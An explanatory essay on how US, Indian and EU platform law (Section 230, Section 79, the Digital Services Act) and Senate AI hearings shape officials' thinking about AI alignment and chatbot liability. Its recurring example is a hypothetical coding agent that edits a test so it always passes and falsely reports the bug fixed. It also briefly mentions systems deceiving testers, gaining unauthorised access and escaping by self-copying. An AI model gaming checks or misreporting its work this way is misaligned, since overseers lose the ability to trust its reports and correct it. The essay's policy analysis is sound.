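# How governments' earlier fights over platform regulation shape the way they interpret AI alignment

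## Platform law, safe harbour and what alignment means

Platform regulation is the law governing online services that carry content posted by their users. It settles who is legally responsible for a user's post, what the service must take down and who decides. AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals and follow the values that its developers, its users or society intend. Misalignment is the failure to achieve this. Governments in India, the European Union and the United States had argued over platform regulation for a decade or more before they took up AI alignment.

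An official who hears "AI safety" may think of a post that somebody ought to remove, or of a system with the wrong goals. Officials who think of the post tend to ask for labels and takedown orders and to worry about censorship, while those who think of the system will want to know how it behaves when nobody is checking its work. Platform framing is the habit of treating an AI system as an online platform, or its output as platform content, and so applying platform law's questions and remedies. How useful that habit is to an official depends a good deal on platform law's assumptions, which differ from place to place.

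### Outputs and goals

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local businessman and gets the false answer that he went to prison for fraud. This is an output-level concern, meaning a concern about the content a model produces. Deepfakes, slurs and dangerous advice are other examples. A lawyer can point to the offending sentence, compare it with defamation law and ask who must delete it or pay damages.

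Suppose a company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to fix a bug, and an automatic test scores the fix. The agent leaves the bug in place, edits the test so that it always passes, and reports that the job is done. This is a goal-level concern because it is about what the system is trying to do, rather than about slurs or libel in what it writes. Goal-level concerns also include systems that deceive their testers or gain access that nobody gave them.

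The distinction is less clear than these examples make it seem. Developers infer a system's goals largely from what it does, so outputs are evidence in both cases. The false claim about the businessman might have a deeper cause, such as training that rewarded confident answers more than true ones. Deleting the claim would then leave the cause in place, and the system could still make false claims about other people. Liability could do better than deletion, since a developer who keeps paying damages has a reason to change the training. But it creates that incentive only when a victim can see and trace the harm, and the doctored test may have no such victim for months.

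### The problem that safe harbour solves

An intermediary is a service that carries, stores or finds other people's content, such as a host, a social network or a search engine. It handles far more material than its staff could read. If the law treats it as the author of everything it carries, it has a strong reason to delete whatever looks risky. But if the law never holds it responsible, someone defamed by an anonymous user may have nobody to sue. The usual compromise is safe harbour, which protects an intermediary from liability for content that others supplied, often on conditions.

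The protection also affects content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, demote, label or keep what users post. *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230* (Inserra, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours the American law, recounts two early American cases that show how. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court dismissed a libel claim against CompuServe, an early online service, because the company neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held Prodigy answerable for a user's accusations of fraud against a brokerage. Prodigy had content guidelines and removed posts that broke them, which the court took as editorial control. A service that moderated its boards was therefore at greater legal risk than one that did not, a problem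 lawyers call the moderator's dilemma.

### The United States: immunity and the charge of censorship

Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an amendment by Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden. The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* sets out two protections. Subsection (c)(1) covers what a platform leaves up, providing that no provider or user of an interactive computer service counts as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Under (c)(2), which covers what a platform takes down, a provider is not liable for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even where the Constitution protects that material.

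Section 230 shields a platform from liability for content provided by "another" information content provider. It defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A platform that helps to make content is therefore a provider of it and loses the shield for that content. This happened to Backpage, a classified advertising site whose adult section included ads for trafficked minors. Courts at first protected the site, Inserra writes, but later rulings found that it had become an information provider itself by rewriting ads. Courts have only begun to answer whether a chatbot's developer is in the same position. Section 230 also does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has had an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims.

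Courts read the first protection broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements for merchandise celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received many threats. AOL removed posts when he complained, but new ones appeared, and he sued. The courts held that his claim treated AOL as a publisher, which Section 230 forbids. So in American law, telling a platform about a harmful post does not by itself create a duty to remove it. In India and the EU, notice or knowledge does put a platform's protection at risk, as the statutes below show.

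Some critics of the law have since argued that platforms remove too little, citing trafficking, terrorism and harm to children, while others say they remove too much, mostly from one political side. The good-faith clause is an obvious target for the second group, because it lets a company take down lawful opinion and owe the speaker nothing. To people who suspect bias, this looks like a federal licence for private censorship. President Donald Trump took up the complaint in his executive order on social media moderation, "Preventing Online Censorship", of 28 May 2020. President Joe Biden revoked the order on 14 May 2021, according to the editorial notes in the U.S. Code.

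Defenders of Section 230 answer that weakening its protection would lead platforms to remove more content. Inserra cites the 2018 trafficking exception as proof, arguing that platforms that feared liability silenced a wide range of lawful conversation about sex. The worry is reasonable, but the episode is weak evidence on the political complaint because the 2018 law exposed platforms to liability for what they hosted. Congress could instead narrow the protection for what they remove, and the episode doesn't show how companies would respond to that.

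The courts are also reducing the law's practical value. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability but does not give immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology news site Techdirt and has long defended the law, argued in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* that the ruling removed the law's most important benefit, the power to end a bad case at the earliest moment. This matters because a motion to dismiss typically costs a company $15,000 to $40,000, by the estimates Inserra cites, while a case that goes through discovery and trial can cost hundreds of thousands.

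### India: who may order a removal

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, 2000 also starts from immunity and attaches conditions. The text appears in the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's legislation database as *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases*. An intermediary is not liable for third-party information that it hosts or makes available if its role is passive, meaning that it either only gives access to a communication system or does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or modify the information. It must also observe due diligence and follow any guidelines that the central government prescribes. It loses the protection if it conspired in or aided the unlawful act, or if it fails to remove unlawful material "expeditiously" after gaining actual knowledge of it or receiving a government notice.

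The clause about guidelines has turned out to matter most, because it lets the ministry change the conditions for immunity without a new Act of Parliament. The ministry used this power to issue the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules of 2021. *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), a memo by the law firm Freshfields, describes how the rules work. They cover anyone who receives, stores or sends electronic records on another person's behalf, including telecom operators, web hosts, search engines, payment sites and marketplaces. The rules required intermediaries to publish terms of use, remind users of them once a year and remove unlawful content within 36 hours of a court order or government notice. An amendment of February 2026 cut the deadline to three hours and added duties for AI-made material. Social media platforms with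 more than five million registered users in India have heavier duties. A company that fails to comply loses its safe harbour and may face criminal liability.

Indians who lived through the platform disputes of the 2010s will associate platform law with arrests. Before the Supreme Court decided *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* on 24 March 2015, ten cases had come to light in which the authorities used a law on offensive online messages against ordinary speech. *Case Law, India, Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (McCully, 2015) reports that many of them involved the arrest of people who had criticised politicians on social networks. The Court struck down that law and kept the removal clause of Section 79 but narrowed it. The passage, quoted in a later judgment in the legal database CYRILLA, ties an intermediary's duty to act to knowledge of a court order, because it would be "very difficult"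 for companies like Google and Facebook to judge millions of requests themselves. Any order must also keep to the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution permits limits on speech. Daphne Keller, who teaches internet law at Stanford, calls the decision one of the defining rulings of modern internet law. In *Filtering out free speech*, she writes that the Court left courts and government agencies, rather than companies, to decide what is illegal.

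The Court's passage refers to a "notification by the appropriate Government or its agency" as well as to court orders, and the mention of agencies made the next dispute possible. The government has built a portal called Sahyog through which officials send removal orders to platforms. X Corp, formerly Twitter, argued that officials could order takedowns only under Section 69A of the Act, a separate provision. On 24 September 2025, the Karnataka High Court upheld the portal and ruled that a foreign company cannot claim the free-speech rights of Article 19, which belong to citizens, as the digital-rights group SFLC.in reports. The court also read the removal clause of Section 79 as an independent power. X Corp has appealed, according to Live Law's *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice To Centre On X Corp's Appeal* (2026).

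The courts have not yet given a final answer. The Supreme Court has stayed four High Court cases about the portal, and the government wants those cases moved to the Supreme Court (Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). On 11 September 2026, the Bombay High Court indefinitely adjourned the petitions of the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*).

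The government and its critics disagree about what this power is for. The government presented the 2021 Rules as an answer to worries about "lack of transparency, accountability and rights of users", in the words of its press release *Government notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules 2021* (PIB, 2021). It later added safeguards, in force since 15 November 2025, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) describes as making removal transparent and proportionate in *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025). Critics remain unsatisfied. In August 2026, Singh's *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* reported that officials were using the removal clause against posts by journalists, political parties and activists, and that users had little legal recourse. The ministry has begun to discuss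 whether to reconsider safe harbour immunity altogether, according to an Indian Express report cited by SFLC.in (2026).

### The European Union: from voluntary codes to audits

European law has had a safe harbour since the eCommerce Directive of 2000. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 keeps that law's main ideas and structures, as Keller and Barata, in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, point out. Articles 4 to 6 grant immunity by type of service, and EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) gives the wording:

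- A "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, is not liable if it does not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. India's Section 79 has almost the same words.
- A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery. It must leave the information unmodified, and it must delete its copy on learning that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered its removal.
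- A host, which is what a social network is in law, is not liable for what users store with it so long as it has no actual knowledge of illegal content. Once it has that knowledge, it must act expeditiously to remove the content or block access. The protection does not extend to a user who acts under the host's own authority or control.

*Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that, under the older directive, the Court of Justice protected services that played a "neutral" role but not those that played an "active" one. Article 7 of the DSA addresses the moderator's dilemma by ensuring that a provider does not lose immunity merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith. Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor. Official orders against content must give a legal basis, a statement of reasons and information about redress, and the platform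 must pass the reasons on to the user. The text of Section 79 alone requires much less of an Indian notice.

The DSA defines content moderation as activities, automated or otherwise, that aim to detect and address illegal content, or content that breaks the service's terms, where that content comes from "recipients of the service". People now use the phrase loosely about AI. A developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests is shaping their own product, which is not moderation under the Act's definition.

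The Act places further duties on the largest services. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, becomes a very large online platform (VLOP) or very large online search engine (VLOSE) once the European Commission designates it. It must then assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for a list of harms to society, and pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

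EU policymakers learned from regulating platforms that companies' promises needed checking. The large platforms had dealt with disinformation under a non-binding code of practice, which its signatories revised in 2022. In February 2025 it became the first official code of conduct under the DSA, and *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes that it now gives authoritative guidance on reducing risk. The yearly audit also covers commitments under such codes, so an outside auditor now checks whether platforms keep them.

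The same article describes how an open-ended legal term took its meaning from the people already working on the problem, which bears on AI as well. The DSA's risk provisions never mention disinformation, which appears only as an example in the recitals, the explanatory preamble. Officials, researchers and campaigners came to treat it as a central risk through years of shared conferences and research, and that reading then became part of the guidance. Agreeing that disinformation was a risk did not mean agreeing on what to do about it. When Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, pressed platforms early in the Gaza war to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content, civil society groups accused him of encouraging the suppression of political speech.

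### What each regime takes for granted

These laws apply very differently to the two examples from the start. The businessman's complaint is of a familiar kind in all three places, because it involves a sentence, a victim and a company that could delete the sentence, although the courts have yet to settle who counts as its author. The coding agent's edit to the test falls outside all three sets of laws, because no user supplied it, no member of the public saw it, and there is nothing to take down. The European duties for very large services come closest to covering it, because they extend to risks from "the design or functioning" of a service, including its algorithms. But they apply to platforms and search engines with a mass audience, and an agent working inside one company's software department is neither.

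| | Who speaks | What the harm is | What triggers a duty | What the remedy is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US: Section 230** | The user, unless the platform helped create or develop the content | Unlawful or objectionable speech by somebody else | Nothing in Section 230 itself; duties come from other laws, where its exceptions apply or the platform is a co-author | A claim against the speaker; removal if the platform chooses |
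| **India: Section 79 and the 2021 Rules** | A third party, with the intermediary in a passive role | An unlawful act that somebody commits through online content | A court order or government notice, plus standing due diligence | Removal by a deadline; loss of immunity for failure |
| **EU: DSA, Articles 4 to 6** | The recipient of the service | Illegal content | For hosts, actual knowledge | Prompt removal or blocking; possible liability for failure |
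| **EU: DSA, very large services** | Users, with the service's design shaping what spreads | Illegal content and wider harms to society | 45 million monthly users and designation by the Commission | Risk assessment, changes to the service, yearly audit |

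## How officials reason from social media to AI

Officials usually compare a new technology with one they already know. Many of the American senators who took up AI in 2023 compared it with social media, which they were still trying to regulate. Such a comparison may be only a way to open a speech, or it may determine which agency oversees the technology and what companies have to do.

### How an analogy shapes policy

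The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, from a brain or an alien to a weapon or the new electricity. Maas describes five stages at which an analogy can affect what happens to a technology:

- Analogies affect what people build. Some scholars argue that calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" kept engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its early model, the EV1.
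- They affect who studies the results, and how. Legal scholars arguably had more to say about software once they saw a likeness between code and legal text.
- They help to decide what reaches the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by dwelling on the injuries, an approach that has worked less well against "killer robots".
- They point the policy debate towards certain problems and tools. Anyone who calls AI a product is likely to think of product-safety law, which can miss risks that arise while a developer is still building the system.
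- They influence statutes and judgments. Plaintiffs in copyright suits call image generators "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training images. Critics of that description prefer the image of an art inspector who takes every possible measurement. A collage suggests infringement, whereas an inspector's notes suggest fair use.

The comparison with social media mostly affects agendas, debates and statutes, where officials do their work. It can also affect institutions, as the "cyberspace" metaphor did. For over a decade, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

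Lawyers have their own reasons to apply old categories to new things. Courts, especially in common-law countries, reason largely by likeness to earlier cases. Like everyone else, judges and legislators also reach for the example that comes most easily to mind and are more comfortable with the rules they already have. Extending a law tends to take less work than writing one, and it avoids reopening an old compromise. Maas uses the legal term "incompletely theorized agreement" for this last advantage, meaning that people who disagree about why a rule exists can still agree on what to do in the next case. For example, a senator who thinks platforms remove too much content and one who thinks they remove too little can both vote to deny AI companies Section 230's protection, without settling which complaint is right.

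It is harder to say how much a metaphor changes people's opinions. Maas cites a 2011 experiment on crime policy in which some participants were given a description of crime as a "beast" and others a description of it as a "virus". Those given the "beast" description tended to recommend law-and-order responses. Those given the "virus" description put more weight on measures like those of public health, though a smaller majority still favored law and order. One experiment is weak evidence about legislators, who answer to voters and have lived with social media for years. Their experience could make the comparison with social media more powerful than a metaphor in a questionnaire, or it could make them more alert to its faults.

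The larger danger in law is that a borrowed term stays in use after it stops being useful. Legislators often regulate one thing as a stand-in for another, but the second can occur without the first. The Outer Space Treaty dealt with nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union later developed a system that could position them in space without technically putting them in orbit. Maas calls this "governance misspecification". Similarly, an AI rule that uses harmful content as a stand-in for harm would not cover damage that an AI system does without publishing anything, as the coding agent with the doctored test does.

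### Mentions and borrowings

At a single Senate hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses compared AI to the printing press, the atom bomb, early mobile phones, cars, nuclear power plants, railways and a faulty ladder. Politicians make comparisons constantly, and most of them never influence a bill, so a comparison alone doesn't show that earlier regulation shaped American AI policy.

A mention of social media is therefore weak evidence that platform disputes have influenced AI policy. Strong evidence is a borrowed piece of law:

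- a definition, such as an AI rule that applies to "intermediaries";
- a duty, such as opening company data to outside researchers;
- an office, such as one regulator for both platforms and AI;
- a remedy, such as a takedown deadline or the loss of immunity.

Each of these determines what somebody must do, and a drafter had to choose it over alternatives.

The test needs care because governments used audits, licences and disclosure long before platforms existed, so an AI rule can resemble a platform rule without coming from it. The resemblance is stronger evidence of borrowing when the AI bill also copies wording from the older statute, refers to it or has the same sponsor. A platform rule that legislators reject can count too. If they write a clause to keep Section 230 from applying to AI, they are still responding to a question that came from platform law. The test concerns only a rule's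 origin, and a borrowed rule may be excellent.

### What senators took from social media

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened the hearing of 16 May 2023 by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," he then said, according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He said the results were predators, toxic content and the exploitation of children. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, had spent the previous week on four bills about the abuse of children on social media, a problem he said had gone unaddressed for almost two decades. Chris Coons said Congress must not be as late again. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI who testified that day, agreed that the country had acted too slowly.

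In July, Blumenthal said the mistake with social media had been "to delay and disregard the danger" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). In September, Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that Congress had in effect outsourced social media to the world's biggest corporations. He called the outcome "nearly an unmitigated disaster" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025).

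These are all mentions, and the two senators did not mean quite the same thing by them. Blumenthal mostly complained about harmful material that platforms had left up. Hawley also spoke of harm to children's mental health, but in a floor speech that December he said that the technology companies "censor the living daylights out of anybody they don't like", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). They could share a bill despite their different grievances, as the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement would predict.

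That bill was the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, describes a clause that would remove Section 230 immunity in cases involving the use or provision of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other material. People harmed by such models could sue in state or federal court. Whether AI companies already have that immunity is a separate legal question. The bill is strong evidence that the senators were reasoning from social media to AI, because they proposed amending a platform statute. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on 13 December 2023, but the request failed.

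Blumenthal and Hawley's wider plan is a more mixed case. In September 2023, they set out a blueprint for legislation in *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It would exclude AI from Section 230 and create an independent oversight body, according to *Oversight of AI*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's account of the hearing that followed. The table compares the plan's main parts with the closest models raised at the hearings.

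| Part of the framework | Nearest model at the hearings | Evidence of borrowing from platform policy |
|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 protection for AI | Section 230 | Strong: it names the platform statute |
| Information about models for independent researchers | A bill by Amy Klobuchar, Coons and Bill Cassidy to give researchers access to social media data | Fairly strong: a similar duty, and Klobuchar raised it in May |
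| An independent oversight body | Peter Welch's proposed commission for social media and AI; also the drug and nuclear regulators | Mixed |
| Licences for high-risk AI development | Nuclear plants and drug approval | Weak |

Licensing was the most demanding proposal, and it drew little on the debate over platforms. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, argued for it in May by pointing out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence. Marcus preferred the Food and Drug Administration's approach, under which a company must show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it. Regret about social media may have made senators more willing to consider licensing.

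Some witnesses resisted the comparison. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Klobuchar that it was tempting to use the frame of social media, "but this is not social media". He described ChatGPT as a single-player experience, in which one person asks for text, checks it and can ask again. The text reaches a crowd only if that person posts it somewhere. The distinction was convenient for Altman, whose company would rather not inherit the platforms' reputation, but it is correct about ChatGPT. Marcus made a related point to Graham, distinguishing generating content from reproducing it. Both men still wanted companies to answer for harm, and neither rejected regulation.

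### Other ideas at the same hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six of the subcommittee's Oversight of AI hearings in 2023 and 2024. They produced 15 hours of recorded testimony from 21 witnesses, on subjects that included journalism and election deepfakes as well as general rules. Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. The next step was a thematic analysis, a method in which a researcher labels passages of text and groups them into recurring ideas. Most passages ran to about three lines. Leach wanted to know which shared understandings of AI came up, and found three that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took over:

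- AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would help with curing cancer and climate change, and added that its current systems could not do so. When Blumenthal later spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses", with the same two examples, the qualification had gone.
- AI is inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image.
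- American AI carries American values. Leach calls this "AI nationalism" and links it to warnings about China and to a preference for light regulation.

Leach's findings don't include the comparison with social media. Leach was looking for ideas that served the industry, guided by Langdon Winner's work on the politics of technology and Steven Lukes's on hidden forms of power. Regret over social media mostly didn't serve the industry. Senators raised it themselves as a warning to the companies, so a search for industry narratives could easily miss it. Leach also doesn't report how often each theme appeared, so the study can't show whether social media came up more or less often than China, though it clearly came up a great deal in the May transcript.

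Still, Leach's themes help to explain, as regret alone does not, why senators who wished they had moved faster on social media showed little interest in slowing AI down. In May, Hawley asked the witnesses about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Blumenthal replied that the rest of the world would not wait, and Booker said that no body existed to enforce a pause. For them, acting early meant writing rules while development continued. Leach regards this as a failure of imagination that suited the companies. But Booker's objection about enforcement is practical, and a senator could hold it without believing that technology has a will of its own.

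### Is preemption a new Section 230?

Officials again recalled Section 230 in the dispute over preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same subject. Marcus had already made a practical case for a single rule in May 2023, when he warned that companies might have to retrain expensive models for each state if Missouri and California had different requirements. But in September, Blumenthal spoke warmly of the enforcement powers of state attorneys general, an office that both he and Hawley had held.

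On 18 March 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing to mark Section 230's thirtieth year. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued there that Congress was about to repeat itself. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he described Section 230 as a "meta-law", a law that decides who will govern an industry rather than how. He argued that the first such law is often the last major one because it determines who has the power to resist later corrections.

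Carson offered two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, the statute itself was a mistake. Congress was right to protect platforms that moderate in good faith, since the *Prodigy* ruling had punished them for it, but it did not need to grant broad immunity for what users post. Courts could have worked out those rules case by case. In the second, the statute was defensible but the courts interpreted it badly. Before 1996, a distributor that knew about specific harmful material and kept distributing it could be liable, even if it had not written the material. The *Zeran* decision ended the distinction between publishers and distributors online, and later rulings extended the immunity to recommendation algorithms and product design.

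Carson argued that either way, the law stopped developing. Courts had no occasion to decide what platforms owe the people they harm. Federal law overrode the states' attempts, and Congress could not find a majority to change a statute that powerful companies had come to depend on. Carson expected the same result, with a more important technology, if a law barred states from regulating AI and put nothing in place of their rules. Injured people could not sue, and no federal alternative would exist yet.

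Carson would accept preemption in exchange for a real federal framework. Agencies could set liability standards by category of risk and revise them as the technology changed. Government purchasing could favour independently audited systems, and developers could earn legal protection by submitting to outside review. The framework could also require companies to carry liability insurance, with premiums based on what their systems can do. The protection for audited companies is itself a conditional safe harbour, so Carson borrowed from platform law while criticising its best-known provision.

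The argument is strongest on timing. Carson pointed out that in 1996 only 7 per cent of Americans had internet access, Google did not exist, and Facebook's launch was eight years away, so Congress could not have known what it was protecting. But the claim that Section 230 then stopped changing goes too far, given the trafficking exception of 2018 and the Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 2026. Nor does every preemption law amount to immunity, since a statute could displace AI-specific rules and leave ordinary negligence claims alone. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a bill that partly does this. It would override state laws that conflict with certain provisions but preserve "generally applicable law", including common law. It would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. The bill is about the strongest evidence that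 officials borrow from the platform debate, because its drafters addressed AI liability and ended platform immunity in the same text.

Defenders of Section 230 see the same history as a success. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes this case in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*. The paper says the law spared platforms a constant threat of lawsuits, and credits it with "one of the greatest outpourings of speech and commerce in history". The institute was attacking the Hawley–Blumenthal bill rather than defending preemption, but its reasoning also applies to preemption, since legal protection that helped one young industry grow might help the next.

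This is hard to settle from the record because nobody can observe an American internet that grew up under ordinary tort law. Carson thinks the courts would have coped, while R Street thinks the lawsuits would have been ruinous. Even if R Street is right about the past, the immunity addressed the volume of other people's posts. An AI developer, by contrast, built its model and can test it before release, even though it does not know everything the model will produce. That weakens the case for legal protection, though it does not show that fifty sets of state rules would be better.

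Blumenthal regretted that Congress had waited, but in Carson's account it legislated too soon, for an industry it could not yet understand, and made the result too hard to undo. Congress could follow both lessons by imposing duties early and being slow to grant immunities. But the phrase "don't repeat the mistake of social media" does not specify that approach, and a legislator could quote it for or against almost any bill.

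### Early action against which danger?

The slogan also leaves open what Congress should act on. Near the end of the May 2023 hearing, Hawley read out the risks he had noted down: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections. He asked whether he had missed anything. His list did not include loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Marcus remarked that the hearing had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought the emphasis on current risks was appropriate but asked for time to discuss more capable systems as well.

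Much of the list matched senators' experience with platforms. Hawley raised elections because of a paper in which language models predicted public opinion. He compared the danger to that of Google, recalling testimony that the ranking of search results could sway undecided voters. Klobuchar had seen Russian interference on social media, and her staff asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota. The tweet directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Alex Padilla of California recalled that platforms had spent too little on moderation in languages other than English and asked whether AI companies would do better. These were sensible questions about real failures, and nearly all concerned what a model would say to the public.

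Officials' experience with platforms does not fully explain what was missing, though. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. That is a striking misreading, and concern about unemployment did not come from social media. Familiar worries other than social media can also distract officials from alignment.

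Senators who began with social media also discussed AI systems' goals when someone raised the subject, sometimes in the language of content. Coons came to an alignment technique through the problem of harmful outputs. He asked whether constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, would work better than teaching a model to avoid examples of harmful content. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to name the rules they would write. Altman proposed testing whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild. Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) lists the witnesses at the subcommittee's July hearing as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

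At the September hearing, two industry witnesses disagreed about loss of control. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised Hawley's advice to learn from social media and asked for safety brakes on any AI that runs the electricity grid or the water supply, so that people would stay in charge. Dally told the senators that uncontrollable general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality". Choosing between their views requires evidence about AI systems, which the history of social media doesn't provide.

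### Where the likeness holds

Ruth Appel, a communication researcher at Stanford, makes the most systematic case for comparing AI with social media in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024). She compares chatbots such as ChatGPT with platforms such as Facebook on 21 features, several adapted from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation, and finds that they match on 12 and differ on 9.

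Social media platforms and AI chatbots both record what users do, adapt to them over time and cover every kind of subject. Both rely on patterns learned from data, and both hide how they reach their decisions. But a chatbot talks with the user, while a platform connects users to one another. A chatbot also normally stops after one answer, whereas a feed can scroll forever. Social media mostly serves communication, and a chatbot can also write software or check a calculation. Platforms usually remove a post after it has appeared, often visibly. Developers control a chatbot's content beforehand, by training the model, so a user may never learn what it would otherwise have said.

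Appel sees these mostly as differences of degree and thinks the practical lessons still apply. One good lesson concerns transparency. Platforms announced programmes to give researchers access to data, but the researchers then struggled to get or keep it. AI rules could, from the outset, specify stable access and the freedom to publish. Researchers have already proposed a legal "safe harbor" for outsiders who study a company's systems in good faith, first for social media and later, under the same name, for generative AI. Appel's advice to hire local experts around the world also addresses Padilla's worry about languages.

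The analogy between social media and AI is weakest on political bias. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis in early 2024, critics accused the company of anti-conservative bias, much as others had accused Facebook almost a decade earlier. Appel, citing a 2021 New York University report, reports no evidence of such bias on social media, but also cites several studies that found left-leaning answers in language models. The failure of the earlier complaint is therefore not a good reason for officials to dismiss the one about AI.

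The score of twelve to nine should not carry much weight either. It counts "evanescence", the tendency of a medium to fade into the background after use, as much as the ability to serve almost any purpose. One of the matches, content moderation, holds only if the term is used loosely, not as the Digital Services Act defines it.

Appel limited the comparison to content moderation, so none of the 21 features covers whether a system can act outside the conversation or whether it pursues what its developer intended. That was a reasonable limit for a paper about chatbots in 2024. Leach notes that companies including Google and IBM now advertise agents they say can act for users with little or no oversight. Most of Appel's features are of little use for assessing the coding agent that edits its own test, because the important fact is what the agent did to the file.

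## Who is legally the author of a model's answer

When a chatbot falsely tells a user that a local businessman went to prison, a lawyer who knows platform law will first ask whose content the claim is. On a social network, content is usually attributed to the user who typed the post. A chatbot's answer has several possible authors: the user who asked for it, the developer who built the model, and the many strangers who wrote the text the model learned from. The model produced the words, but it is not a legal person, as Tran (2026) notes in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, so nobody can sue it.

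### Three answers under Section 230

Inserra sets out the three-part test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* that American courts often use. Section 230 protects a company if it runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and somebody else created the content. A chatbot company can probably meet the first condition, and a libel claim meets the second almost by definition, so the dispute is over whether somebody else created the chatbot's answer.

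That condition is hard to meet, because anyone who develops information even "in part" counts as a provider of it. Cistulli, in *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, describes two tests that courts use to decide whether a platform has done so. The material contribution test, from a case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, removes protection from a platform that significantly helps to create the harmful content. The neutral tools test favours a platform whose software handles everyone's content the same way. Whether a chatbot company would be protected depends on exactly what its model did.

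In the simplest version of the businessman's case, no website ever accused him of anything and the model invented the story, so the developer looks like the accusation's provider. Developers can reply that a model only remixes what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information never existed in any form before the chatbot published it. That seems right, though a plaintiff who cannot search the training data may struggle to prove this.

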